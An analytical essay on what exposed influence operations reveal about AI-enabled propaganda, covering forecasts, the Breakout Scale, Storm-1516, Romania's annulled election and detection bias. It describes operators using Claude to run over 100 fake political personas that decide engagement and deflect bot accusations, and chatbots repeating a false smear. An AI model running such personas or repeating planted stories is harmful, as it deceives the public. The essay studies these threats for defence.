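# What failed influence operations can and cannot tell us about future AI-enabled threats

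## Influence operations and the forecasts that AI would transform them

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape public debate or decisions while hiding who is behind it. Concealment sets it apart from advertising, lobbying and open propaganda. For example, a government is running an influence operation if it pays strangers to praise it under invented names, but not if it praises itself on its own television channel. Since 2016, social media companies, governments and independent researchers have exposed well over a hundred influence operations and judged many of them to have had no effect. Over the same years, software that writes text and makes images became cheap and good, and many experts expected it to make covert campaigns far more dangerous. Anyone forecasting that danger has to decide how much the past failures should lower their estimate of it.

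Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, use a very similar definition, "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". They point out that under this definition the message can be true and the sender can be anyone, including a fellow citizen of the people targeted. Operators don't always want to change minds. Some try to rouse people who already agree, and others flood a discussion with irrelevant material to draw attention away from an awkward story.

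### Who runs them, and how

Governments run many influence operations through ministries, armies, police forces and state media, and some keep permanent teams for them. Political parties tend to run campaigns around elections. Activists, extremist groups and people who earn money from clicks also run them. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) adds private contractors to the list. It cites a count of about $60 million in contracts for political campaigns between 2009 and 2020, which is probably too low. Contractors make it harder to tell whose interests a campaign serves. They also make it harder to keep AI tools from people who would misuse them, because a marketing firm has many legitimate reasons to buy access.

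An operation usually passes through four stages. Someone writes or films the content, then someone sets up accounts to carry it, which may belong to invented people, fake local newspapers or copies of real news sites. The content then has to spread through paid advertisements, bots that inflate the number of likes, a platform's own recommendation system, or a real person with a following. Finally, an audience has to see it, believe it and perhaps act on it.

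The most prized route through the third stage is narrative laundering, which means planting an invented story and passing it through intermediaries until real people repeat it. Russian military intelligence, for example, ran a website called the Inside Syria Media Center, which listed invented journalists on its staff, and sympathetic publications reprinted its articles. The scheme failed when articles under the invented names began to plagiarise one another and an editor asked why. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, traces the same method through three American elections in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). Russian operators placed articles in independent news sites under a false name in 2016, hired unwitting freelance journalists in 2020, and funnelled money to well-known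 right-leaning influencers in 2024.

Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election shaped most people's expectations of influence operations. The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that belonged to the oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, employed people to pose as Americans online. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), the agency cost about $1.25 million a month to run and produced more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. It spent only about $100,000 on advertisements over two years. The committee concluded that the agency wanted to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton, and beyond that to set Americans against one another. In May 2016 it spent $200 promoting two opposing protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston at the same time, using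 one Facebook page for Texan nationalists and another for American Muslims. Both sides turned up and shouted at each other. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans came into contact with the agency's material between 2015 and 2017. That figure was widely repeated, but contact can mean no more than scrolling past a post, and Christopher Bail and colleagues later found no substantial change in the attitudes of Twitter users who had interacted with the agency's accounts.

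### What the forecasters expected from AI

If paid staff and more than ten million posts could do that much, a machine that wrote the posts for almost nothing looked alarming. In December 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called a future of AI-powered campaigns "likely inevitable", but said it might not be very disruptive if societies prepared. Goldstein and colleagues, who came from CSET, the AI company OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, published a fuller forecast in January 2023. They had gathered 30 specialists for a workshop in October 2021, and grouped their predictions by actors, behaviour and content, three categories that disinformation researchers already used.

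On actors, they expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, and more varied ones, and to give an advantage to hired firms that automated their writing. On behaviour, they expected larger campaigns, cheaper versions of existing tactics such as testing a message on one platform before moving it to another, and new tactics, above all chatbots that would argue with targets one to one. On content, they expected messages to become more persuasive, because a model can write like a native speaker, which many foreign propagandists cannot do. They also expected campaigns to become harder to detect, because platforms often find networks of fake accounts by spotting identical text, and a model can word every post differently.

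The economic argument under these predictions fits in a line of algebra. Suppose a propagandist can write *L_h* posts an hour or review *L_r* machine-written posts an hour, and that a fraction *p* of the machine's posts are usable. If running the model costs next to nothing, the machine saves money whenever

*L_r* / *L_h* > 1 / *p*

If half of a model's output is usable, it saves a propagandist time as long as they can review posts more than twice as fast as they can write them. Someone who can write 10 posts an hour or check 100 would produce 50 usable posts an hour with the model instead of 10. Even if only one in five outputs were usable, the model would save time once checking was more than five times as fast as writing. This is a strong argument, and later events confirmed it, but it covers only the first of the four stages and leaves out the cost of getting anyone to read the posts.

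Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists but much less sure how, and they did not predict that AI would decide an election. The models available to them became incoherent over long passages, invented facts and could write only about 1,500 words at a time. They listed money, weak messages and early detection as limits on existing campaigns, and thought AI might partly remove them. They also noted that, besides a capable model and access to it, an operation needs a way to distribute its material and an audience ready to believe it.

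Popular forecasts were blunter. More countries held elections in 2024 than in any earlier year. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the 2026 Midterms* (2026), that year's American presidential election "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'", and experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud.

### How the predictions turned out

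Graphika, a company that maps networks of social media accounts, checked the 2023 predictions in November 2025. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) sorted nine operations that they and other researchers had documented, most of them Russian or Chinese, under the same three headings. They concluded that the expectations of more sophisticated and convincing operations had been "largely overstated".

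The predictions about quantity held up. CopyCop, a Russian operation that uses language models to rewrite articles from real news outlets, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, had published more than 4,500 videos with synthetic voices by 2023. The prediction about contractors also held up. Researchers traced part of Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that clones newspaper websites, to a Moscow marketing company. Graphika found X accounts that used the methods of Sneer Review, an operation of likely Chinese origin, to post for and against China and in favour of Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's BJP. That mixture suggests a commercial operator serving several clients.

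The quality of the content declined. CopyCop sometimes published articles with the instructions to the AI model still in the text. In videos from Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, the presenters' lips did not match their words. A network that Graphika called Falsos Amigos disguised articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as independent news but left the CGTN logo on some of the pictures. None of the nine cases involved chatbots arguing with people one to one. Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system for profiling users and tailoring messages to them, but Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign that worked that way.

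Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also found that the operations had little reach among real users, but the evidence for this is weaker. They relied on publicly visible engagement, such as likes, comments and shares, rather than a full grading on the Breakout Scale, Ben Nimmo's six-category rating of how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts. Shadow Play had gathered 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discounted those numbers because some of the videos had no comments and others had comments that looked fake. That inference is reasonable, though many people watch videos without commenting. They also report that VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, judged that CopyCop had very high visibility, even though its posts drew little engagement.

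A study of operations that researchers have found cannot test the prediction that AI will make some operations harder to find, because any that escaped detection would be missing from its sample. The bad grammar and stray logos in Graphika's cases show that many operators are careless, but not necessarily all.

AI companies and platforms reached a similar conclusion about 2024. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that December that the feared risks "did not materialize in a significant way". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use over the year and just over 1% in the final weeks before the American vote. Meta's statement is direct evidence because its staff can see activity on their own platforms, although the company also had an interest in the answer. Anthropic's figure is weaker evidence because it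 counts voters asking about polling stations together with people misusing the models, and a propagandist needs only a tiny share of a model's traffic.

The warnings returned for the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that foreign operatives were using ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, though it was unclear whether they had used those methods to target the midterms. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened just as the tools got cheaper.

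One operation then did reach a large audience. On October 20, a likely AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Graphika and others connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in a day before X suspended the account. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it, though Talarico still won the election.

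News organisations drew the same conclusion as in 2024. CNA (2026), the Singaporean broadcaster, reported that neither AI advertisements nor foreign meddling seemed to have swayed the result, though experts told its reporters that the real damage might be deeper divisions and lost trust. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded much the same about the advertisements. Many of those advertisements were not influence operations, because the campaigns behind them openly put their names to the deepfakes. A candidate's victory is also weak evidence that a smear had no effect, since Talarico might have won by more without it.

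### A puzzle, and a way to reason about it

The models have improved enormously since Goldstein and colleagues wrote. Operatives have adopted them and produce more content, but most exposed operations still reached few people. Some people think this is because writing was never the hard part, so making it easier changed little. They consider the threat overrated and expect the failures to continue. Others think the failures are misleading. They argue that the public sees mainly the clumsy operations, from the years when operators were still learning to use the tools, and that the Talarico video is an early example of what competent operators can do.

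The two sides can state their disagreement in terms of probability. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing new evidence. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a prior of 20% to the claim that AI-enabled influence operations will change the result of a national election within five years. Then, during an election year, investigators expose many such operations and find that none reached a large audience. The forecaster might put the probability of a year like that at 40% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of one half.

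Of 100 equally likely worlds, the claim is true in 20, and 8 of those produce a year of visible failures. It is false in the other 80, and 64 of those produce one. The forecaster knows the real world is one of the 72 with visible failures, and the claim is true in 8 of them, or about 11%. Odds give the same answer faster. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of one half gives 1 to 8, or about 11%.

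The fall from 20% to 11% depends entirely on that ratio of one half. Someone who thinks a real threat would have been visible by now will choose a smaller ratio and end up below 11%. If exposed operations would look weak whether or not the threat was real, the ratio should be close to one, and at 0.9 the same year of failures lowers the forecast only from 20% to 18%.

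## Stating what an operation was for and what counts as failure

The right likelihood ratio depends on what the exposed operations failed to do. The false video about James Talarico drew a large audience but he still won, so it succeeded if the aim was to get attention and failed if the aim was to keep a Democrat out of the Senate. It may also have succeeded if its makers mainly wanted Texans to spend a week arguing about an invented scandal, or wanted a large audience figure to show their employers. A failed operation is one that did not achieve a stated aim, so any claim that an operation failed has to name the aim.

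A forecaster needs to judge failure by the aim named in the forecast. If many operations tried to change votes in a given year and none did, that is evidence against a forecast that AI-enabled operations will decide a national election. It has almost no bearing on a forecast that they will drive critics off social media, because an operation can silence critics without changing any votes.

Investigators rarely see an operation's orders. Leaked documents, contracts and testimony are the best evidence of its aim, followed by its conduct. The Internet Research Agency, for example, ran at least 55 Twitter accounts that posed as local news services for American cities and posted almost nothing but real news from local outlets. An earlier study by Linvill, Warren and others, which Linvill and Warren (2023) recount in *Paths to Influence*, found that the accounts chose stories portraying the world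 as dangerous, especially for minorities, far more often than the outlets they copied from did. This choice makes more sense if the agency wanted to change what Americans worried about than if it wanted to spread falsehoods.

Analysts have to state an operation's aim before they look at its results. If they choose the aim afterwards, they can always find something the operation achieved, such as frightening the people who exposed it. The opposite mistake is to count every operation that didn't swing an election as a failure, since few openly funded campaigns could meet that standard either.

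### Eight aims, and what would show failure on each

The third column of this table lists evidence that people often take for proof of failure and that leaves the question open.

| Aim | What would show failure | What would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Few real people saw the material, by view counts with bots taken out | Few likes or comments |
| Engagement | Real users seldom replied, shared or followed | Low views per post, if the chosen few did reply |
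| What people talk about | The planted story took up no more of the conversation than before | Surveys that find opinions unchanged |
| Beliefs | People who met the story, at first or second hand, think the same as similar people who did not | Fact-checkers refuted it |
| Votes | Turnout and choices were what they would have been anyway | The favoured candidate lost |
| Officials' decisions | Officials acted as they would have without it | Most voters never heard of it |
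| Silencing critics | Critics post as often as before, and readers can still find them | Nobody shared the attackers' posts |
| Pleasing a paymaster | The client stops paying | The public took no notice |

*Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) would shorten this list. It argues that influence is a change in behaviour, measured against what people would have done without the operation, and that everything else is an intermediate step. Someone can see a message without taking it in, take it in without believing it, or believe it without acting on it, so a view count measures only access. That is true of views, but a contractor paid by the view has reached their goal once the views arrive, whatever the client hoped for. The paper's comparison with what would have happened without the operation is more useful, and it applies to nearly every row of the table.

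Silencing critics is the aim outsiders are most likely to misread, because the attackers don't need anyone to like or believe their posts. In October 2019 Daryl Morey, then general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, tweeted in support of protesters in Hong Kong. Thousands of troll accounts affiliated with China flooded him with replies, and he apologised. The trolls weren't the only pressure on him, since Chinese broadcasters and sponsors were cutting ties with the team at the same time. Before the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, activists used the hashtag #GenocideGames to draw attention to China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. Accounts affiliated with China posted tens of thousands of messages under the same hashtag, many of them about something else. Measured by shares or followers, those messages failed, but they made the activists' posts harder to find.

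Linvill and Warren's model explains why this can work. They give each idea *i* in a discussion a strength *s_i*, and define its prominence *z_i* as its share of the total:

*z_i* = *s_i* / (*s_1* + *s_2* + … + *s_N*)

Suppose criticism of a government has a strength of 20 in a discussion with a total strength of 100, so it makes up 20% of what people see. If the government's accounts add 100 units of other material, the critics' share falls to 20 out of 200, or 10%. The criticism is then half as prominent, even though nobody has changed their mind. This calculation assumes that readers come across ideas in proportion to their strength, but a platform's recommendation system can show an idea more or less often than that, for instance by burying spam.

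Operators can also try to change how common a view appears to be. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. The Taiwanese interviewees, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials, saw deception as one part of a wider effort to distort how widespread certain stories seemed online. A politician who reads social media to learn what supporters think may respond to a view that seems common there even if the supporters don't hold it.

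The last row of the table matters because funders usually learn about results from the people they pay. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation of the Doppelgänger operation, quotes the claim "Our narratives are embedded in the worldview of Western citizens", which a manager in Moscow would have trouble checking. An operation can therefore run for years without changing anything abroad, so its survival is poor evidence that it works.

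### The Breakout Scale

Most public verdicts on influence operations concern the first two rows, and many rest on the scale Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020). The scale is meant to rate operations as investigators find them, using only data that others can observe and check. The lower categories depend on how many platforms the material is on and how many communities it has reached. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper.

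Take an invented story that a mayor has bought a villa with public money.

- **Category One:** the story stays in one community on one platform, such as a single Facebook group.
- **Category Two:** it spreads in one direction only. Either several communities on Facebook pick it up, or the same community passes it around on both Facebook and Telegram.
- **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several social media platforms.
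- **Category Four:** it leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets amplify it.
- **Category Five:** a celebrity, a candidate or someone else with a high profile repeats it.
- **Category Six:** it leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, for example if the council suspends the mayor. An operation that includes a call for violence also belongs here.

The scale's main advantage is speed. Investigators can apply it while an operation is still running and revise the rating as new data arrive, as Nimmo explains in a chapter of a Carnegie Endowment collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). It also lets them compare a Russian network on Telegram with a Chinese one on YouTube, which a raw count of likes does not allow, and it directs attention to the journalists and politicians who carry a story beyond the community where it started.

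In that chapter Nimmo presents the scale as a measure of an operation's potential for impact, and says it is not meant to assess the wider effect of influence operations on democratic debate. Readers still often treat a rating as a measure of that wider effect. A story can reach Category Four because a newspaper printed it, even if no reader took it seriously. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin argue, conversely, that a story few people see may still matter if it reaches someone already close to acting. The categories are also ranks, so the step from Two to Three need not be as large as the step from Five to Six. By Nimmo's wording, a call for violence is enough for the top category, however few people read it.

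*Impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) lists the Impact-Risk Index and the Response-Impact Framework alongside the Breakout Scale. The research group EU DisinfoLab developed the Impact-Risk Index for single hoaxes. It also starts from virality and engagement, so it shares the Breakout Scale's main limitation.

### An operation that did not try to go viral

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a case that fell into that blind spot, a commercial service that sold political influence to clients in several countries, all outside the United States. Its operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with a political persona. Claude wrote their comments in the right language and the prompts for their pictures. It also chose whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore each post by someone else, which Anthropic considered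 the most novel part of the case.

The Hacker News (2025), a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic's investigators identified at least four client campaigns. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others supported political figures in Kenya and Albania. The operator kept a structured record of each persona's history to keep the persona consistent across both platforms, and set the accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm if accused of being bots.

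No post went viral. The operator wanted the personas to last and had them push moderate opinions over a long period. The service operated on two platforms and probably in several communities, so it would rank no higher than Category Three on the Breakout Scale. The rating would be the same whether people who encountered the personas came to trust them or quickly forgot them.

Anthropic reported that the accounts engaged with "tens of thousands" of real ones. With a little over 100 fake accounts, that is a few hundred contacts each. The figure counts any contact, including liking a stranger's post. Anthropic published nothing showing how many people answered, came back or changed their minds. The clients were buying activity, so they may have been satisfied, or they may have been wasting their money.

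The operation did not go viral, but that was not its goal. Anthropic banned the operator, so nobody will find out what another year of patient work would have achieved. This makes it a censored case, meaning one stopped before its result could be known. Counting it as a failure would mistake the success of Anthropic's investigators for a weakness in the method.

Anthropic called for new ways of evaluating operations that depend on relationships and on joining communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, responds to that call. It accepts the Breakout Scale for operations that seek virality and proposes a framework that also covers three other routes: conversations between one person and an AI, the integration of fake personas into communities, and information held in AI models. All three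 routes are plausible. Google's and Microsoft's chatbots, for instance, repeated the accusation against Talarico to people who asked about it, and a count of shares on X would not include those conversations.

The wider framework is harder to apply. Anyone can count the platforms on which a story appears, but only the platform can see private messages, and only the company that runs a chatbot can see what it told its users. Nimmo left such things out partly because outsiders could not check them. An investigator who includes them will often have to write "unknown" where the Breakout Scale would give a number. That is better for forecasters, because an unknown result should not change a forecast the way a failure does.

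### Eleven invented stories about Zelenskyy

It is easier to test whether an operation changed what people talked about, because public conversation leaves a record. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) tested this for Storm-1516, the Russia-linked group behind the Talarico video.

Storm-1516's purpose is fairly clear. According to EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate*, VIGINUM concluded that the group wanted to discredit the Ukrainian government in Western eyes and weaken European support for aid to Ukraine. Between July 2023 and December 2024 it released at least 65 false stories. Twenty-one were about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife Olena Zelenska, and 11 of those accused the couple of buying luxuries, including yachts, a French vineyard, a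 Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. The group laundered its narratives through paid influencers with large followings.

The 11 stories suited measurement because their words were so odd. Practically nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Bugatti together before the group did, and nobody could discuss the story without the word. Warren and colleagues counted all posts on X that named Zelenskyy or Zelenska, about 75,000 on an average day, and then the posts that also contained a story's keywords. Dividing the second number by the first gave the story's share of the conversation. They did this for nine weeks per story: four before its release, the week that began on the day of release, and four after. That made 99 observations, to which they fitted the equation

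*y_it* = *a_i* + *B_0* Week0 + *B_1* Week1 + *B_2* Week2 + *B_3* Week3 + *B_4* Week4 + error

*y_it* is the share for story *i* in week *t*, and *a_i* is that story's normal level in the four weeks before release. Each *B* is the average rise above normal in one of the weeks after release.

Warren and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort a random sample of 40,000 posts about the Zelenskyys into posts that implied the couple was corrupt, posts that debunked the idea, and the rest. They did this because counting keywords cannot separate posts that spread a story from posts that mock it, or show whether talk of yachts merely replaced other talk of corruption. As a third measure, they used Google Trends to compare searches for each story with all searches for Zelenskyy.

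| Measure | Four weeks before | Release week | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with the story's keywords | under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 | +1.6 (uncertain) |
| Posts on X that imply corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | no clear change | no clear change |
| Google searches for the story | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 | +0.8 |

In the week after a planted story was released, its keywords appeared in an average of nearly 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy, or about 40,000 posts at the usual volume. Linvill said in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), that any marketing company would celebrate such a share. Posts implying corruption rose from about 10% to 17%, so the new stories added to the talk of corruption instead of displacing it. Fact-checkers answered nearly every story, often quickly, but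 posts debunking the corruption claims made up about 0.3% of the sample.

Fake accounts could have inflated these numbers, but VIGINUM found no widespread use of bots, and the results held when Warren and colleagues removed the fifth of accounts with the fewest followers. The Google searches are stronger evidence against this kind of inflation, because an operator who fakes posts on X has little reason to fake searches as well. The language model missed many accusations of corruption. When two research assistants checked 299 of its labels, it had flagged only 58% of the posts they considered accusations, though they agreed with 87% of its flags. It probably undercounted accusations both before and after a release, which matters little for the size of the rise unless the model recognised Storm-1516's stories more easily than other accusations.

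The keyword result is the more reliable of the two findings on X, because other news doesn't explain a sudden interest in Bugattis. If Russia released a story in a week when Ukrainian corruption was already in the news, some of the rise from 10% to 17% would have happened anyway.

The effect was brief. Accusations of corruption returned to their normal level a week later, and the stories faded within a month. Warren and colleagues compare the campaign to a course of medicine that needs regular doses. They calculate that the 11 releases increased talk of corruption by about 10% over the 78 weeks. Corruption made up about a tenth of the conversation, so the increase was about one extra post in every hundred.

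They also estimate that if the group's other stories did as well, the group accounted for 7 to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout. That is too high for any single topic. The five weekly figures for X add up to about 11% of one week's conversation per story, so 21 stories about the Zelenskyys over 78 weeks would average about 3%. The 11 stories may also have spread unusually well, since gossip about yachts and sports cars is more interesting than most propaganda.

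The study contains no evidence about whether people believed the stories, because Warren and colleagues surveyed nobody, and a person who searches for "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may be a believer, a sceptic or a reporter. They note that support for Ukraine fell among Republican-leaning Americans and not among Democrats, but Republican politicians had been arguing openly against the aid, which is enough to explain the drop. They argue that an operation may not need people to believe its stories. If legislators take their cue from what their supporters discuss, a story can influence policy by making an opinion look common. They add that earlier studies compared people who saw Russian posts with people who did not, and so missed everyone who heard a story second-hand.

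Some politicians picked up Storm-1516's stories. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against money for Ukraine. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that JD Vance, now vice president, had also repeated one. Hybrid CoE's *The impact of Kremlin disinformation* (2024) lists such repetition among the established indicators of success and puts Storm-1516 in Category Five. But Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine in April 2024, after months of delay, and both politicians already opposed the aid. The group got people to talk about its false stories but did not stop that aid package. Whether it lengthened the delay or weakened support for later packages is unknown.

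### Romania's annulled election

An influence operation's largest effect sometimes comes from the response to it. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been far behind in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending and had become famous largely through TikTok. On December 4 the president declassified intelligence documents that described some 25,000 TikTok accounts becoming active shortly before the vote, and one user who had paid $381,000 to others who promoted Georgescu. The documents suggested Russian involvement. Two days later, with Romanians abroad already voting in the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 repeat, which Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won.

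The evidence about money was more complicated than the first accounts suggested. The user who had paid $381,000 was a Romanian, whom prosecutors detained in March 2025. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced another part of the campaign, a set of paid influencer videos, to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate. The videos described an ideal president without naming one, and Georgescu's supporters filled the comments with his name. The party confirmed that it had paid for a campaign but said that others had diverted it.

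In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot after the annulment and described a broad Russian effort against Romania. These accusations are weaker evidence than a payment record. The traced payments came from Romanians and do not establish that Russia paid for the videos that made Georgescu famous, though hidden domestic money can also fund an influence operation.

If the aim was to make Georgescu president, the operation failed because judges stopped the election, so it is another censored case and not proof that such campaigns are weak. If the aim was to damage Romanians' trust in their elections, the annulment probably did more damage than the videos could have, especially since the judges acted before anyone had established who paid or how many votes had moved. The case belongs in Category Six of the Breakout Scale because it produced a policy response, and it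 would belong there even if the videos had not changed a single vote.

A forecast of harm from influence operations therefore has to specify whether it includes harm caused by the response to them, such as Romania's cancelled election. If it does, the probability of another cancelled election depends as much on courts and governments as on anything a propagandist can do with a language model. A forecast that counts only changed minds should leave Romania out until there is evidence about whether the operation persuaded voters there.

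## Working out which operations get detected and published

Forecasters can learn only from published operations. Before an operation is published, someone has to notice it, work out who is behind it, and choose to publish the finding. Some operations drop out at each step. If successful ones drop out more or less often than failed ones, the success rate in the published record will be wrong. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases we see differ systematically from those we don't.

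### How one campaign came to light

In January 2026, accounts on X posted 90 messages with the hashtag #capacityauction, which refers to the auctions that help set electricity prices in much of the eastern United States. Most of the messages linked to news stories, including several genuine local reports on the auction. Others included AI-generated cartoons in which data centre owners grew rich while families opened their electricity bills.

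Two companies later made the campaign public. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that had written comments and made images for it while posing as Americans. In late August, X announced it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, calls this X's first public takedown in years. The hashtag appears in both X's screenshots and OpenAI's findings, so they were probably describing the same campaign.

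Each company saw a different part of the operation. OpenAI could read the operators' prompts, which were in Simplified Chinese, and a strategy document they had uploaded. It concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. A platform can see IP addresses, login patterns and devices. DiResta, who studied such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, points out that these signals can place a network in China without revealing who runs it or whether the government gave the orders. Outside researchers lack those signals, but they can follow an operation from one platform to another.

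*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, an outside researcher who helped measure Storm-1516's stories about Zelenskyy, checked X's announcement by searching an archive of suspended accounts for the hashtag. He found at least 59 accounts that had each posted two or three times before X suspended them, and none had received any engagement. X's announcement drew 3.2 million views, so it reached far more people than the campaign did.

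The chance that an operation becomes public is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a platform notices 60% of operations of a certain kind, can attribute half of those, and publishes two-thirds of the ones it attributes. In total, it publishes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.67, or 20%, of these operations. Even if it noticed all of them, it would publish only a third.

### From the published share to the true success rate

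Let *s* be the share of all operations that succeed at some named aim. Let *d_s* be the probability that a successful operation becomes public, and *d_f* the probability that a failed one does. Then the share of successes among published cases is

*p* = *s* × *d_s* / (*s* × *d_s* + (1 − *s*) × *d_f*)

The published success rate is the number of published successes divided by the total number of published operations. If 20 of 100 operations succeed and 80 fail, the true success rate is 20%.

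| Successes that become public | Failures that become public | Published successes | Published failures | Share of published cases that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2 | 40 | about 5% |
| 30% | 30% | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 8 | about 56% |

The same set of operations can therefore look almost harmless or mostly effective. The published odds of success equal the true odds multiplied by *d_s* / *d_f*, so true odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 20 if successes are five times harder to see than failures, and 5 to 4 if they are five times easier to see. Because only this ratio matters, a company that hires more investigators and finds twice as many successes and twice as many failures will publish twice as many cases with the same distortion.

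A forecaster has to infer the true success rate from the published cases. Suppose 3 of 60 published operations succeeded, which is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If failures are five times as likely as successes to be detected and published, the true odds are 5 to 19 and the true rate is about 21%. If successes are five times as likely, the true rate is about 1%. More cases would not resolve this uncertainty, because it is about how operations come to be detected and published.

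If 20% of operations succeeded and investigators detected successes and failures equally well, the chance that 40 independent published cases would include no successes would be about 1 in 7,500. If successes were one-fifth as likely to be detected as failures, the chance would be about 1 in 7. A long run of published failures is therefore strong evidence of a low success rate only if we believe investigators would have detected the successes.

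How likely an operation is to be detected depends on its aim. An operation that seeks a large audience exposes itself when it gets one. Analysts quickly traced Storm-1516's video about James Talarico, for example. An operation that seeks to earn people's trust, or to frighten a critic into silence, succeeds without any public sign. Anthropic found the commercial service with 100 patient personas because its operator used Claude, not because the personas' readers became suspicious. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often operations win attention and understate how often quieter methods work, so a forecaster should apply the formula to each aim separately.

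An operation needs time to succeed, and every extra week gives investigators another chance to find it. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), DiResta recalls that the Internet Research Agency worked for almost three years while no platform was looking for it, and that some of its accounts gained several hundred thousand followers. Platforms began hunting for such accounts in late 2017, and DiResta has not seen comparable success since. The obvious explanation is that the hunting worked, though recent successes may also be harder to see. If the hunting is the reason, the failures since 2017 are evidence about operations on policed platforms, but much weaker evidence about operations on platforms that have stopped looking.

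### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes in unusual detail an operation that became public almost by accident. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister that month. Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

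The user proposed six lines of attack:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi
- sending Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration, from email accounts that posed as foreign residents
- stirring up anger about the cost of living through fake accounts and local internet users
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- turning attention to American tariffs and away from China
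- spreading cheerful material about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the user came back and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six topics, all but Inner Mongolia. The refusal had kept ChatGPT out of the planning, but the operators had evidently gone ahead without it.

The status report included a hashtag that translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found it on X, on the art site Pixiv and on the blogging service Blogspot, along with memes that accused Takaichi of far-right connections. One Pixiv account's posts included four cartoons marked as AI-generated, apparently made with another company's model. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and most tweets had no engagement. According to the user, the platforms had taken down almost 200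 of the operation's accounts within the first few days.

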